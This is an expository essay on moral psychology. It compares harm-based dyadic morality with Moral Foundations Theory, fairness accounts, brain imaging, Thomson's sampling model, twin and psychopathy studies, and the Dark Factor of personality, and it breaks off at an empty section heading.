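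The theory allows for wide variation in values. On this account, conservatives moralise chastity and patriotism more than liberals do because they see more harm in violating them. Schein and Gray calculate that if people recognised 5 kinds of agent, 20 kinds of damaging act and 15 kinds of patient, they could combine them into 5 × 20 × 15 = 1,500 kinds of wrong. The variety of moral concerns is therefore no evidence for many separate mechanisms. Schein and Gray compare the moral foundations to musical genres, which are useful for sorting songs but do not explain how anyone hears music. They add that if "purity" just means a tendency to moralise deviant sex, then saying that someone condemns bestiality because of purity explains nothing.

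### Wrongs without victims

Haidt's story of sex between the siblings Julie and Mark looks like a counterexample. He and his colleagues wrote it so that nobody is harmed. Readers disapproved but couldn't explain why, which Haidt took as a sign that people condemn first and look for harm afterwards.

Schein and Gray object that the researchers decided the story was harmless but the readers never agreed. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015, they also asked participants whether they believed the sex would have no bad consequences. Participants did not, even after an interviewer argued with them. Someone afraid of flying would also struggle to explain the fear if nobody let him mention danger. Schein and Gray also cite a 1993 study in which Haidt and colleagues interviewed adults in Philadelphia and Brazil about consensual incest. About 64% thought it deserved punishment,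 and 59% identified a victim.

In 2014, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested more directly whether people add harm after judging an act wrong, to justify the judgement. If they do, they should see less harm when they have no time to look for a justification. Participants rated how immoral various acts were and said whether each had a victim. The acts were clearly harmful, such as murder, clearly harmless, such as taking the bus, or supposedly harmless violations, such as rubbing faeces on a Bible. Half of the participants had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the other half had to answer intuitively under a tight time limit. The hurried group saw more harm. In another experiment, participants read about acts such as desecrating a Bible and then looked at pictures of children. Reading about these acts led them to see more suffering in the children's faces but not more boredom,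 so they were not just seeing everything more negatively.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that people see harm only when they need to justify condemning an act, but they do not show that perceived harm caused the condemnation. Schein and Gray's own theory includes the opposite effect, called dyadic completion, in which people who see an act as wrong tend to infer a victim. Gray and his colleagues found that this happens automatically, so a quick impression of harm could result from a quick moral judgement.

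Later experiments used made-up verbs to address the direction of cause. Participants read sentences such as "John gished Mary" and judged John under time pressure. They condemned him more when he gished her intentionally than when he did it by accident, and more when she cried than when she laughed. Nobody could have had an opinion about gishing beforehand, so the signs of harm must have caused the difference. But this only shows that harm is enough to make an act seem wrong, which Haidt and his colleagues have never denied, and the dispute is about whether anything else is enough.

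### Is purity different, or just weird?

Researchers who believe in separate mechanisms usually compare purity with harm, since these two seem the least alike. Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that such comparisons are unfair because the stories about harm tend to describe serious, familiar acts, while those about purity describe bizarre ones, such as having sex with a supermarket chicken or getting plastic surgery to add a tail. Any difference in how people respond may arise because the purity stories are weirder or less serious.

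The point about seriousness applies to a 2011 study by Young and Saxe, who found that whether an act was accidental affected people's judgements of incest less than their judgements of killing. They concluded that people think about purity and harm differently, but a difference in seriousness could produce the same result. Suppose people always halve their condemnation when an act is accidental, and rate deliberate murder 8 and deliberate incest 4 on a ten-point scale. They would then rate an accidental killing 4 points lower than murder, but accidental incest only 2 points lower than deliberate incest, despite applying the same rule to both. Gray and Keeney also replaced the bizarre stories with examples of impurity that participants had supplied, such as pornography and prostitution, and the special link that others had reported between impurity and bad character disappeared.

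Chakroff and Young (2015) reported one such link. People in their experiments gave less weight to mitigating circumstances when explaining impure acts, which the researchers took as support for different kinds of morality. Schein and Gray would reply that any bizarre act makes people wonder about the person who did it.

A result from Rottman and Young (2019) is harder to explain away. They varied how often someone committed a violation and how large it was. People's judgements of harmful acts, such as violence, depended heavily on both, while their judgements of purity violations, such as sacrilege and deviant sex, changed relatively little. If a single process handled both kinds of violation, the judgements should have changed in similar ways. The weirdness of purity violations doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a later experiment, people condemned larger harms more than smaller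 ones even when the acts were weird, but they did not condemn larger purity violations more.

Gray's theory could still fit even this result, because it concerns perceived harm, and people may not see a second act of sacrilege as doing much more damage than the first. Researchers could test this by asking the same people how much harm they see. If they see more harm in repeated sacrilege but think it no more wrong, that would count against the theory. If they see no more harm either, the result would fit the theory, but Gray would have to explain why harm to a soul doesn't add up as harm to a body does.

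Gray and his colleagues reasonably object that the concept of purity is too vague. In a review of the research, they counted at least nine popular understandings of purity violations, ranging from disrespecting God to touching faeces. A mechanism for purity would need a more definite input. But critics can say much the same about harm once it includes damage to souls and social order.

The two sides also disagree about what a single dataset shows. Gray and Schein (2016) reanalysed a survey about genetically modified food, in which some people said they would oppose such food whatever its benefits. Scott and colleagues, who ran the survey, had linked this opposition to disgust. Gray and Schein reported that perceived harm accounted for 30 times more of the variance in these people's moral judgements than disgust did. Scott and colleagues replied that this was false.

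### What overlap can prove

Schein and Gray's most general argument against separate foundations is that people's answers about them overlap too much. They report correlations above 0.87 between judgements of purity and harm. They also cite correlations from the questionnaire Graham and colleagues designed to measure the foundations: 0.88 between authority and loyalty, 0.80 between purity and authority, and 0.72 between harm and fairness. They write that if taste buds overlapped like this, pure sugar would taste salty as well as sweet.

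The questionnaire figures are weaker evidence for a single core than they look. In all three pairs, both foundations are associated with the same political side, so two separate factors could produce the correlations without any factor common to all five foundations.

Schein and Gray have a stronger result from people's ratings of stories, in which the five foundations often formed a single scale with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89. Alpha measures how consistently a set of scores rises and falls together. For k scores with equal variances and an average correlation of r, the formula is:

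**alpha = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]**

If each foundation had one score, an alpha of 0.89 implies an average correlation of about 0.62 between foundations. If every pair correlated at that level, the first component would account for about 70% of the variance. That would be a large general factor in moral judgement, although part of it could come from how people use rating scales, since some people may rate every story more harshly than others do.

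Haidt, Graham and Ditto point out that overlap refutes only strong modules. In their SPSP post, they also accuse Gray and his colleagues of claiming in the introductions to their papers that harm is the whole of morality, then testing the weaker claim that harm is "central", meaning more important, frequent or accessible than other concerns. Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept the weaker claim, at least for Western cultures, and concede that their earlier writing sometimes gave the impression that all the foundations matter equally in everyday life. They also accept dyadic completion. The evidence that harm comes to mind most easily is strong. When Schein and Gray asked 100 people to name something morally wrong, more than 90% named acts such as murder, theft, adultery or abuse.

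They are less convinced by experiments in which liberals and conservatives gave similar moral ratings. These experiments had between 79 and 111 participants, and Schein and Gray counted political moderates as conservatives. Small samples and mixed groups both make a real difference harder to detect, so finding few differences is only weak evidence that liberals and conservatives judge alike.

In their weaker forms, both sides expect harm to dominate, judgements to overlap and cultures to vary. But they should still make different predictions about two acts that seem equally harmful when only one of them is also impure, disloyal or unfair. Haidt and his colleagues expect people to condemn that one more. Gray expects little difference, although he allows that disgust can strengthen a judgement once people have moralised an act. The evidence mostly favours the view that people have several moral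 concerns. Koleva and colleagues found in 2012 that people's concern for purity predicted their views on abortion, euthanasia and pornography even after accounting for the other foundations and political ideology. Other researchers measured several kinds of appraisal at once and found that injustice mattered strongly to people's judgements, and that impurity and disrespect for authority also contributed substantially.

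Evidence about children gives Gray further support. Rottman and colleagues told seven-year-olds about odd but harmless acts, such as covering one's head with sticks. Children who heard that an act was harmful judged it wrong, and still did three months later. Those who heard only that it was "just wrong" tended to associate it with harm anyway. If people are innately prepared to learn purity rules, children should learn them easily without mention of harm. According to Schein and Gray, however, the early studies suggest that children learn these rules best when told that the acts are harmful.

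### Recent versions of the harm account

Gray has continued to defend a single core. *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) argues that moral judgements differ across cultures but share a theme of perceived harm, which people construct from the universal elements of intention, causation and suffering. In a passage from his book *Outraged*, quoted in Deseret News (2025), Gray calls feelings of harm "the master key of morality" and says that all people judge acts by how harmful they feel. This view is closer to the bold claim of 2012 than to the three-ingredient version.

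Haidt, Graham and Ditto objected that the theory does not explain why liberals and conservatives see harm in different things. Gray and his colleagues responded in 2026 with *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues), which reports twelve studies of people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment. The possible victims fell into four clusters: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. Assumptions about how vulnerable these groups are predicted moral judgements and charitable behaviour, and usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the moral foundations did.

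This is an advance because researchers can measure beforehand whether people see harm differently. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, since someone who thinks the divine is vulnerable probably also scores high on sanctity, and the two measures may partly describe the same concern.

*Representations of moral violations* suggests how to reconcile another pair of seemingly opposed theories, Moral Foundations Theory and an older account of how children tell moral rules from conventions. The paper distinguishes the features people associate with moral violations, on which they widely agree, from the acts they count as violations, on which they differ in predictable ways. If the same distinction applies to Gray and Haidt, Gray could be right about what a moral violation seems like, and Haidt could be right that several different concerns determine which acts seem that way.

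### Fairness as the core

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber proposed a different core in 2013, arguing that the moral sense evolved because people could choose whom to cooperate with. Suppose that two equally skilled fishers catch 12 fish together. If one keeps 8, the other can leave and find a partner who will split the catch equally. If one accepts only 4, she gives up 2 fish that she could have had with another partner. Competition for partners therefore pushes them towards 6 each. If one fisher is twice as productive and would be worth twice as much to any other partner, the same competition leads to a split of 8 and 4. Over many generations, natural selection would favour people who care about dividing benefits in proportion to contributions, because others would prefer them as partners.

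This makes fairness the standard behind all moral judgement, whereas Curry treats it as one domain among seven. A harm theorist would describe a theft as harm to the owner, and a fairness theorist would describe it as an unfair gain for the thief. The two theories can reach different judgements when everyone benefits. The fisher who receives 4 fish for equal work may still be better off than if she had fished alone, but she has reason to complain. To explain her complaint, Gray has to count the two missing fish as harm. Haidt, Graham and Ditto say that fairness repeatedly turned up as a separate concern even in Schein and Gray's data, which is a problem for the claim that harm is the only core.

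Purity is harder for the fairness account to explain, since secret gluttony cheats nobody. Baumard and André later proposed with Léo Fitouchi that people condemn drunkenness, gluttony and casual sex because they think these weaken self-control, and people without self-control make unreliable partners. That would explain much of puritanical morality but not obviously all of it, since it is hard to see how touching a corpse would make anyone a worse partner.

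### Evidence from brain imaging

Brain imaging provides evidence that does not depend entirely on how people use rating scales. Two research groups used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to scan participants as they judged short stories. Each moral story described a violation of one moral foundation, while other stories described only a breach of social convention.

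In 2023, Hopp and colleagues compared average brain activity in 64 participants and found that judging moral violations, as opposed to conventional ones, engaged areas that people use to think about other people's minds. They then looked at finer patterns of activity, because two stories can raise the average activity in a region by the same amount while activating different points within it. A computer can be trained to tell such patterns apart, and the researchers used this method to find a distinguishable pattern for each moral foundation, spread across the cortex. Participants' political orientation also affected how their brains responded to the foundations.

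Khoudary and colleagues had published a similar study in 2022, using a statistical method to find the combinations of brain activity that best separate the types of story. Moral violations differed from conventional ones, and several foundations, including purity, loyalty, physical harm and fairness, separated from the rest. But the groups did not match the theory exactly, because authority differed from loyalty and purity, which theorists usually group with it. Khoudary and colleagues called their results partial evidence for modularity in the brain.

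Both studies fit poorly with completely isolated foundations or with a process that treats every violation alike. They do not distinguish weak modules from dyadic morality. Gray would expect shared activity because every judgement involves intention and suffering, and differences because a betrayed country and a beaten child are different victims. The patterns may also come from understanding the stories rather than judging them, as in the 2011 study by Parkinson and colleagues. A stronger test would have people read the same stories with and without judging them, and check whether the differences between foundations grow when they judge.

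### One standard, different conduct

Even if everyone judges by the same template, as Gray thinks, that would not make anyone good or bad in every respect. Differences in conduct would have to come from how people apply the template and whether they act on their judgements.

People apply the idea of harm very unevenly. Schein and Gray describe two turkey farmers whom the writer Jonathan Safran Foer interviewed. One runs a factory farm where the birds live in tiny cages with their beaks and claws seared off, and he sees farming purely as economics. The other believes his birds have rich mental lives and hates the idea of hurting them. The first farmer might well be an honest neighbour and a gentle father, because he sees victims in those parts of his life but none in the cages. The four clusters that Womick and colleagues found suggest that such differences are common. A person can be quick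 to see harm to the environment and slow to see harm to the police, or the reverse.

Recognising harm is also different from caring about it. Psychopaths can tell that other people have feelings, though somewhat less well than most people, but they lack empathy for others' suffering.

The bookkeeper could be using the same moral template whether she cheats on receipts because she doesn't think a company can be a victim or because she has stopped caring who gets hurt. Only the second cause also removes a reason to be kind to junior staff and honest with her friends.

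## Why separate mechanisms can still produce correlated traits

A person's kindness could still predict her loyalty even if humans evolved separate mechanisms for care and loyalty. An adaptation is part of the design that members of a species share, while a factor summarises differences between individuals. Hearts and lungs evolved to do different jobs, but people with healthy hearts tend to have healthy lungs, partly because smoking damages both. We could not tell from that correlation alone that the heart and lungs are separate organs.

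Mechanisms that everyone has to the same degree do not show up in a factor analysis. Almost everyone has two legs, so number of legs correlates with hardly anything. If all people were equally sensitive to cheating, that sensitivity would add nothing to the correlations between their traits, however much it mattered in their moral lives.

### Thomson's sampling model

Research on intelligence produced the classic demonstration that a general factor does not need a general cause. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman explained this by treating each score as the sum of a general factor and a factor specific to that test. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) recounts that Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require this interpretation. Thomson supposed that the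 mind has many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. Scores on two tests then correlate because the samples overlap.

The same reasoning works for moral tasks. Suppose that being honest about money and being kind to junior staff each draw on 10 elements, such as noticing who will be worse off, resisting an impulse or remembering a promise. The elements vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1, and a person's score on a task is the sum of its 10 elements. Each score therefore has a variance of 10. If the tasks share 5 elements, only those 5 make the scores rise and fall together, so the covariance is 5. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

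**correlation = 5 / (√10 × √10) = 0.5**

The five shared elements are unrelated, so someone can be high on two of them and low on the other three. Together they might still be called a common cause when there are only two traits, but not when there is a third.

| Elements | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | used | not used | used |
| 6–10 | used | used | not used |
| 11–15 | not used | used | used |

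Each trait still draws on 10 elements, and each pair of traits shares 5, so every pair correlates at 0.5. The first component accounts for 67% of the variance. Although no element contributes to all three traits, a general factor with a loading of about 0.71 for each trait reproduces all three correlations exactly, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the two explanations. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concludes that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about how the brain works. *A Gaggle of g's*, an account of their dispute, quotes Thomson calling Spearman's general factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon".

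The models differ in their predictions about what happens when something changes a person. Suppose a year of moving receipts lowers elements 6 to 10 in the bookkeeper by one unit each. Her honesty and kindness would each fall by 5 units, but her loyalty would not change. If cheating had instead lowered a real general factor, all three would have fallen.

Thomson may have been wrong about intelligence. *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests* (Willerman and Bailey, 1987) argues that overlapping samples are probably not the reason mental tests correlate, because at least some abilities seem to be anatomically or functionally independent. The elements of moral traits are also hypothetical. But the model only has to be possible to block the inference from a general factor to a single mechanism. It fits with the weak sense of "module", which allows modules to share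 parts. Fully encapsulated modules would share fewer parts, so a correlation between them would more likely come from something outside them, such as upbringing or halo effects in ratings.

### How one mechanism can look like several

The opposite mistake is to infer several mechanisms from several factors. Children use the same ability to learn the words of any language. But among people who grew up in different countries, those who know many Japanese words don't tend to know many Spanish ones, so a vocabulary test covering both languages would produce two factors.

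A factor analysis could also find several factors if Gray is right that everyone judges by a single template of harm. Suppose that people differ in how strongly they react to harm in general, with a variance of 1, and in how vulnerable they have learned to consider each kind of victim, with a variance of 3. Suppose also that what they learn about one kind is unrelated to what they learn about another. If a person's concern for the environment or the police is the sum of the general reaction and the learned part for that victim, the two concerns correlate at only 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Several questions about the environment would correlate much more strongly with each other than with questions about the police, so the analysis would find a separate factor for each kind of victim. If people did not differ in their general reaction, the two concerns would be uncorrelated, even though everyone used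 the same template.

Circumstances could have a similar effect. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ideas of fairness, dividing things equally and rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the populations psychologists usually study.) They suggest that the two concerns may be more independent in complex societies, which offer people many different ways to live, and more closely tied where social norms are strong. This is speculative, but it is a reason to check whether moral concerns are related in the same way everywhere.

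### How the foundations go together in questionnaires

Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham and colleagues published in 2011. In half of its 30 items, people rate how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is wrong, for instance whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements.

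Graham and colleagues found that five factors described the answers to the questionnaire better than one or two did. Studies in several other countries found the same. But the correlations that five factors imply do not match the real ones very closely, and as Atari and colleagues acknowledge, the model's fit was substantially worse than researchers conventionally require.

The five also fall into two groups. Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they centre on protecting individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding foundations because they are supposed to hold groups together. When Atari and colleagues analysed answers from 262,629 Americans who had used a research website, the individualizing foundations were almost completely separate from the binding ones. Researchers have also looked for this division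 inside language models.

The structure of the moral foundations differs between populations. In Iran, all the foundations were more densely connected than in the United States. A British study found that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might account for the answers. Researchers who used a 20-item version of the questionnaire reached opposite conclusions about whether its structure holds across cultures. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD* (2019), Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz defended the five factors with data from 30 societies, while Iurino and Saucier, who studied 27 countries, concluded that the scores could not be compared meaningfully. Atari and colleagues object that Doğruyol and his co-authors sorted societies into WEIRD and non-WEIRD when the difference is one of degree.

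Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire to deal with these problems. They split fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations, with six items each. People who score high on equality agree, for example, that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, while those who score high on proportionality think harder workers should end up with more money. They developed the items in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then tested them on 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 per country.

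A six-factor model fitted the combined data well, and it still fitted reasonably when the researchers modelled the countries as separate groups. Purity was the weakest of the six. One of its items, about treating the body as a temple, was more closely linked to authority than to purity, and the researchers advise caution in comparing average purity scores between countries. Wild and colleagues (2025) also found that the six foundations were robust as first-order factors, the ones closest to the individual questions.

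The foundations separate cleanly partly because of how Atari and colleagues chose the items. They began the main study with 50 and discarded 14 that were linked to more than one foundation. That is a sensible way to build a questionnaire, but it removes some of the evidence that moral concerns overlap. People can answer the six sets of questions in distinguishable ways, but this doesn't show that all moral concerns fall into six sets.

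Atari and colleagues then looked for clusters among the six foundations. They used a network method that measures the link between two foundations after accounting for their links to all the others.

| Sample | Questionnaire | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| United States (262,629 people) | Original | Care and fairness; loyalty, authority and purity |
| United States (515 people) | Revised | Care and equality; loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality |
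| Ireland, New Zealand | Revised | Care and equality; the other four |
| Peru | Revised | Equality and purity; the other four |
| The other 16 countries | Revised | One cluster of all six |

If natural selection built the foundations into all humans, Egyptians and New Zealanders have the same ones. Yet their moral concerns cluster differently, so the clusters cannot simply reflect the evolved design. Atari and colleagues conclude that the division into individualizing and binding foundations depends on culture and may be mostly a feature of WEIRD societies.

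Finding one cluster in 16 countries doesn't show that there is a single evolved core either, because foundations in the same cluster can be only weakly correlated. Across the 19 countries, equality and proportionality correlated at only 0.21 on average, from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Answering habits could also make the foundations correlate, because agreeing with an item always raises the score for some foundation. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will therefore score high on all six. If this habit varies more within some countries than within others, the apparent structure of morality will also differ between countries.

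### Twins and general personality

Twin studies can show whether the same genes contribute to several moral concerns. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers usually infer that genes account for some of the differences between people, a share they call heritability. Similarly, if one twin's concern for care predicts the other's concern for fairness better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably affect both concerns.

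Zakharin and Bates (2022) analysed two sets of twin data with 2,020 participants in total. They took Moral Foundations Theory to predict that the foundations are heritable and genetically distinct, and that the individualizing and binding groups are also heritable. Their first study found significant heritability for two broad factors that corresponded to these groups, which suggests that the division does not come only from how people fill in the questionnaire. There could still be a general factor above these two, or further genes that affect only one foundation.

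An earlier study of Australian twins by Kevin Smith and colleagues concluded that the foundations were neither heritable nor stable over time. Haidt replied in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that the very short questionnaire the researchers had improvised for the first round was so poor that they had essentially not measured the foundations. This objection is serious because random measurement error makes even identical twins look different, which lowers the estimate of heritability.

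Neither result is direct evidence about whether the foundations are adaptations. Genes build human legs, but the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, because most people with fewer have lost one to injury or disease. A moral foundation could likewise be fully innate and have a heritability near zero. Two foundations can also share genetic influences without sharing a mechanism, since genes that affect one of Thomson's elements would affect every trait that depends on it.

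Attitudes that belong to the same philosophical theory can also have different genetic influences. Utilitarians hold that people should care about everyone's welfare equally and should be willing to harm someone when this prevents greater harm. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports on another study by Bates, which estimated the heritability of the first attitude at 58% and of the second at 42%. The genetic influences on the two were largely independent, so a person genetically inclined to care about everyone equally is not necessarily inclined to sacrifice one person to save five.

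The foundations may go together because some people have more socially desirable personalities overall. Across questionnaires, the socially desirable ends of many personality traits tend to correlate. Some psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of personality, which they think reflects social effectiveness, or how well someone gets on with others. In *The General Factor of Personality (GFP) and moral foundations*, Kawamoto, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017) tested whether people who score high on this factor also endorse the foundations more strongly. They surveyed two samples of Japanese adults (500 and 487 people), using a different personality questionnaire for each.

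The general factor was modestly related to loyalty and had no substantial relation to the other four foundations. Kawamoto and colleagues take this as evidence that social effectiveness and moral values are relatively independent. The result also makes it less likely that a wish to look good explains the correlations among the foundations, because that wish should raise scores on both kinds of questionnaire. But both samples were Japanese and took part online. A factor that reflects social skill also differs from a disposition to treat people well, since a successful fraudster may have a lot of social skill.

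### Psychopathy as a test case

If moral concerns have separate mechanisms, one should be able to fail while another survives. Psychopathy is an obvious test case because it involves a lack of empathy and guilt. Glenn and colleagues predicted in 2009 that psychopathic people would care less than others about harm and fairness but just as much about loyalty, authority and purity. Using a questionnaire in a large online sample, they found lower concern for harm and fairness. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, found the same result when they gave the questionnaire to 222 adult male offenders who had been clinically assessed for psychopathy.

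In other samples, psychopathy went with lower concern for all five moral foundations. Jonason and colleagues found this in 2015, and SPSP's *Do Juvenile Offenders Have Different Morals?* describes the same pattern in imprisoned adolescents. This is closer to what we would expect if people had a single moral disposition.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined nine samples from six studies, with 4,294 participants. Its averages appear below, next to correlations that Atari and colleagues found with the revised questionnaire in a smaller, mostly American sample.

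| Foundation | Correlation with psychopathy, original questionnaire (Marshall and colleagues) | Correlation with psychopathy, revised questionnaire (Atari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| Fairness | −0.17 | Equality 0.32, proportionality −0.06 |
| Loyalty | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Authority | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Purity | −0.15 | 0.43 |

In the combined data, loyalty is the only foundation without a statistically significant link to psychopathy. Purity and authority are less well preserved in psychopathy than Glenn and colleagues predicted. Marshall and colleagues say that the link with care was not significantly stronger than the others, but this is hard to reconcile with their own results. Their 95% confidence interval for care (−0.31 to −0.21) does not overlap with those for purity (−0.19 to −0.10) and loyalty (−0.15 to 0.02).

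The true gap may be larger, because the original questionnaire measures care less reliably than purity, and unreliable measurement shrinks a correlation. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the scale's reliability corrects for this. With the reliabilities from one of Atari and colleagues' samples (0.66 for care and 0.86 for purity), the correlations become about −0.32 for care and −0.16 for purity.

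The contrast is much sharper on the revised questionnaire, where more psychopathic people endorsed purity more strongly than others did. Some of this could come from a habit of agreeing with most statements, which might raise scores for both psychopathy and purity. But that habit would also have raised care scores, which were still lower among more psychopathic people. Several purity items, such as those about foul language or unusual sexual tastes, may let people express disapproval of others without any sympathy for them.

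The studies suggest that concern for care can weaken while concern for loyalty stays about the same, which is evidence against a single underlying level of moral concern. They do not show that the two have wholly separate mechanisms. In Thomson's terms, psychopathy might damage elements such as empathy, which care uses heavily and loyalty hardly uses, while the two share many other elements. The effects are also small. A correlation of −0.26 means psychopathy accounts for about 7% of the variation in how strongly people endorse care.

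These figures measure what people say they value, not how they behave. Anyone can agree that compassion is a virtue, and a manipulative person has good reason to. Marshall and colleagues also combined studies in which participants judged moral dilemmas or ranked reasons for a decision, and psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at only 0.14. Yet psychopathic people are considerably more likely than others to commit crimes and to act immorally in other ways. Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people do, and concluded that they know right from wrong but do not care. If so, a general disposition, such as the proposed Dark Factor (a tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense), could shape how people act even if the six foundations were entirely separate in what people endorse.

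## Evidence for a general factor in moral character

Theories of moral foundations mainly concern what people condemn. Personality psychologists have spent more time on how people treat each other, and several groups report a general factor. In their data, people who are unusually deceitful also tend to be unusually callous, entitled and vengeful. Some use questionnaires about malicious traits and others about virtues. Nearly all rely on somebody's opinion of a person, so they have to show that the factor comes from the person and not from the opinion.

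### The Dark Factor

Psychologists call lasting tendencies to exploit or hurt others "dark traits". The best known are Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which together make up the Dark Triad. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* describes Machiavellianism as a manipulative, callous attitude and a belief that the ends justify the means, and narcissism as self-absorption with a sense of superiority and an extreme need for attention. Researchers have since proposed many more dark traits, which often differ only subtly. People who score high on one tend to score high on the others.

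In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that every dark trait arises from one underlying disposition, which they named the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They defined it as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility, "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that justify doing so. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) explains what each part of the definition covers.

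"Utility" includes money and status, but also pleasure and the feeling of being superior, so it need not involve financial gain. For example, one questionnaire item is about whether people would gladly pay a small sum to see a classmate they dislike fail an exam.

"Disutility" is any material, emotional or physical harm to someone else, and D covers several attitudes to that harm. The bookkeeper who moves receipts might hardly notice that getting her bonus this way harms anyone, which is closest to psychopathy. She might know that a colleague will get the blame and carry on anyway, as a Machiavellian person would. Or she might enjoy seeing the colleague blamed, which would be sadistic.

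The last part of the definition concerns excuses. The bookkeeper might believe that she deserves more than the firm pays her, that business is a jungle, or that anyone too stupid to check receipts deserves to lose money. D requires only that she have some belief that she thinks justifies what she does.

### What the studies of D found

The four original studies covered nine traits. The table paraphrases one questionnaire statement for each trait, taken from the examples in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality* (Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues, 2021). People who agree with a statement score higher on the trait.

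| Trait | Example statement |
|---|---|
| Egoism | It is hard to get ahead without cutting a few corners. |
| Machiavellianism | I like to get my way through clever manipulation. |
| Moral disengagement | Other people misrepresent themselves so much that inflating my credentials is hardly a sin. |
| Narcissism | I know I am special because everyone tells me so. |
| Psychological entitlement | I deserve more than other people do. |
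| Psychopathy | I can be mean to others. |
| Sadism | It would be exciting to hurt people. |
| Self-interest | I look forward to hearing others praise me. |
| Spitefulness | I would sometimes suffer a little to see others get the punishment they deserve. |

The nine questionnaires had 93 items. Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler found a general factor that matched their definition, although about a quarter of the items had low loadings on it. Two of the questionnaires missed the harmful side of their traits. The narcissism questionnaire mostly measured grandiosity, and the self-interest one measured a desire for praise and success, which rarely harms anyone else. The researchers left self-interest out of their later work.

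After D was separated out, some of what remained of each trait was not especially harmful in itself. Narcissism still included an assertive, outgoing style, and psychopathy included poor impulse control. These remainders rarely improved predictions that already used D, particularly predictions of behaviour. This is some evidence against the view that each dark trait has its own cause, because on that view what is specific to spite or entitlement should help predict how people act.

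In one of the four studies, 1,261 adults from a German survey panel answered all nine questionnaires in 2014, and 470 of them did so again almost four years later. People kept much the same rank on D. Their D scores in 2014 predicted their scores on the separate dark traits in 2018, often about as well as their earlier scores on those same traits did. When someone's traits changed, the change could be traced to a change in D.

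In their 2019 paper, Moshagen and colleagues set out to make a shorter and better questionnaire. They gave 184 items about twelve dark traits to visitors to a website about D, most of whom had heard of it in the news. They selected 70 items, with shorter versions of 35 and 16, and tested these on new samples. One group of 537 people completed tasks that measured how they divided money and whether they behaved sadistically. At least ten days after answering the questions about D, another 498 people were given a chance to avoid a boring search task by cheating. D was substantially related to all three kinds of behaviour, which is the best reason to think that it measures more than a willingness to describe oneself unflatteringly.

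### Why a good fit proves little

Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler used a bifactor model, which has the same structure as the earlier example of nine moral measures with a general factor and three group factors. For an item about manipulation, the model is:

**answer = (general loading × D) + (specific loading × specific factor) + error**

The specific factor covers what the Machiavellianism items share beyond D, and the model treats it as unrelated to D. More recent versions replace the original traits with five themes: callousness, deceitfulness, narcissistic entitlement, sadism and vindictiveness.

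A bifactor model often fits well simply because it is flexible. A stricter model, in which D influences the answers only through the nine traits, puts more constraints on the loadings. For example, if Machiavellianism has a loading of 0.8 on D, the part of the trait that D doesn't explain has a loading of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. An item with a loading of λ on Machiavellianism must then have a loading of 0.8λ on D and 0.6λ on that remaining part, so the ratio between the two is 4:3 for every Machiavellianism item.

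The bifactor model lets each item have its own ratio. With 93 items and nine specific factors, it has 186 loadings to adjust, while the stricter model has 102. Because the stricter model is a special case of the bifactor model, the bifactor model can never fit worse, even if D has no direct influence on any answer.

Model fit also cannot rule out Thomson's alternative, in which many unrelated elements contribute to overlapping sets of traits. Moshagen and colleagues point out that random subsets of the items produce almost the same D, and they take this as support for a single disposition, in line with Spearman's work on intelligence. But the same thing would happen under Thomson's model, because any large random set of items draws on most of the same elements. The longitudinal results also fit both accounts, because if an element that many dark traits share grows stronger, those traits will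 rise and so will the factor that summarises them.

Some of the generality may also come from how researchers chose and worded the items. Only 10 of the original 93 items described something good, so people who tend to agree with statements would have scored higher on almost everything. The 2019 questionnaire largely fixed this by balancing the two kinds of item, and a single factor still appeared. But Moshagen and colleagues had kept the items that measured D best, which makes a single factor more likely.

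### D, Honesty-Humility and agreeableness

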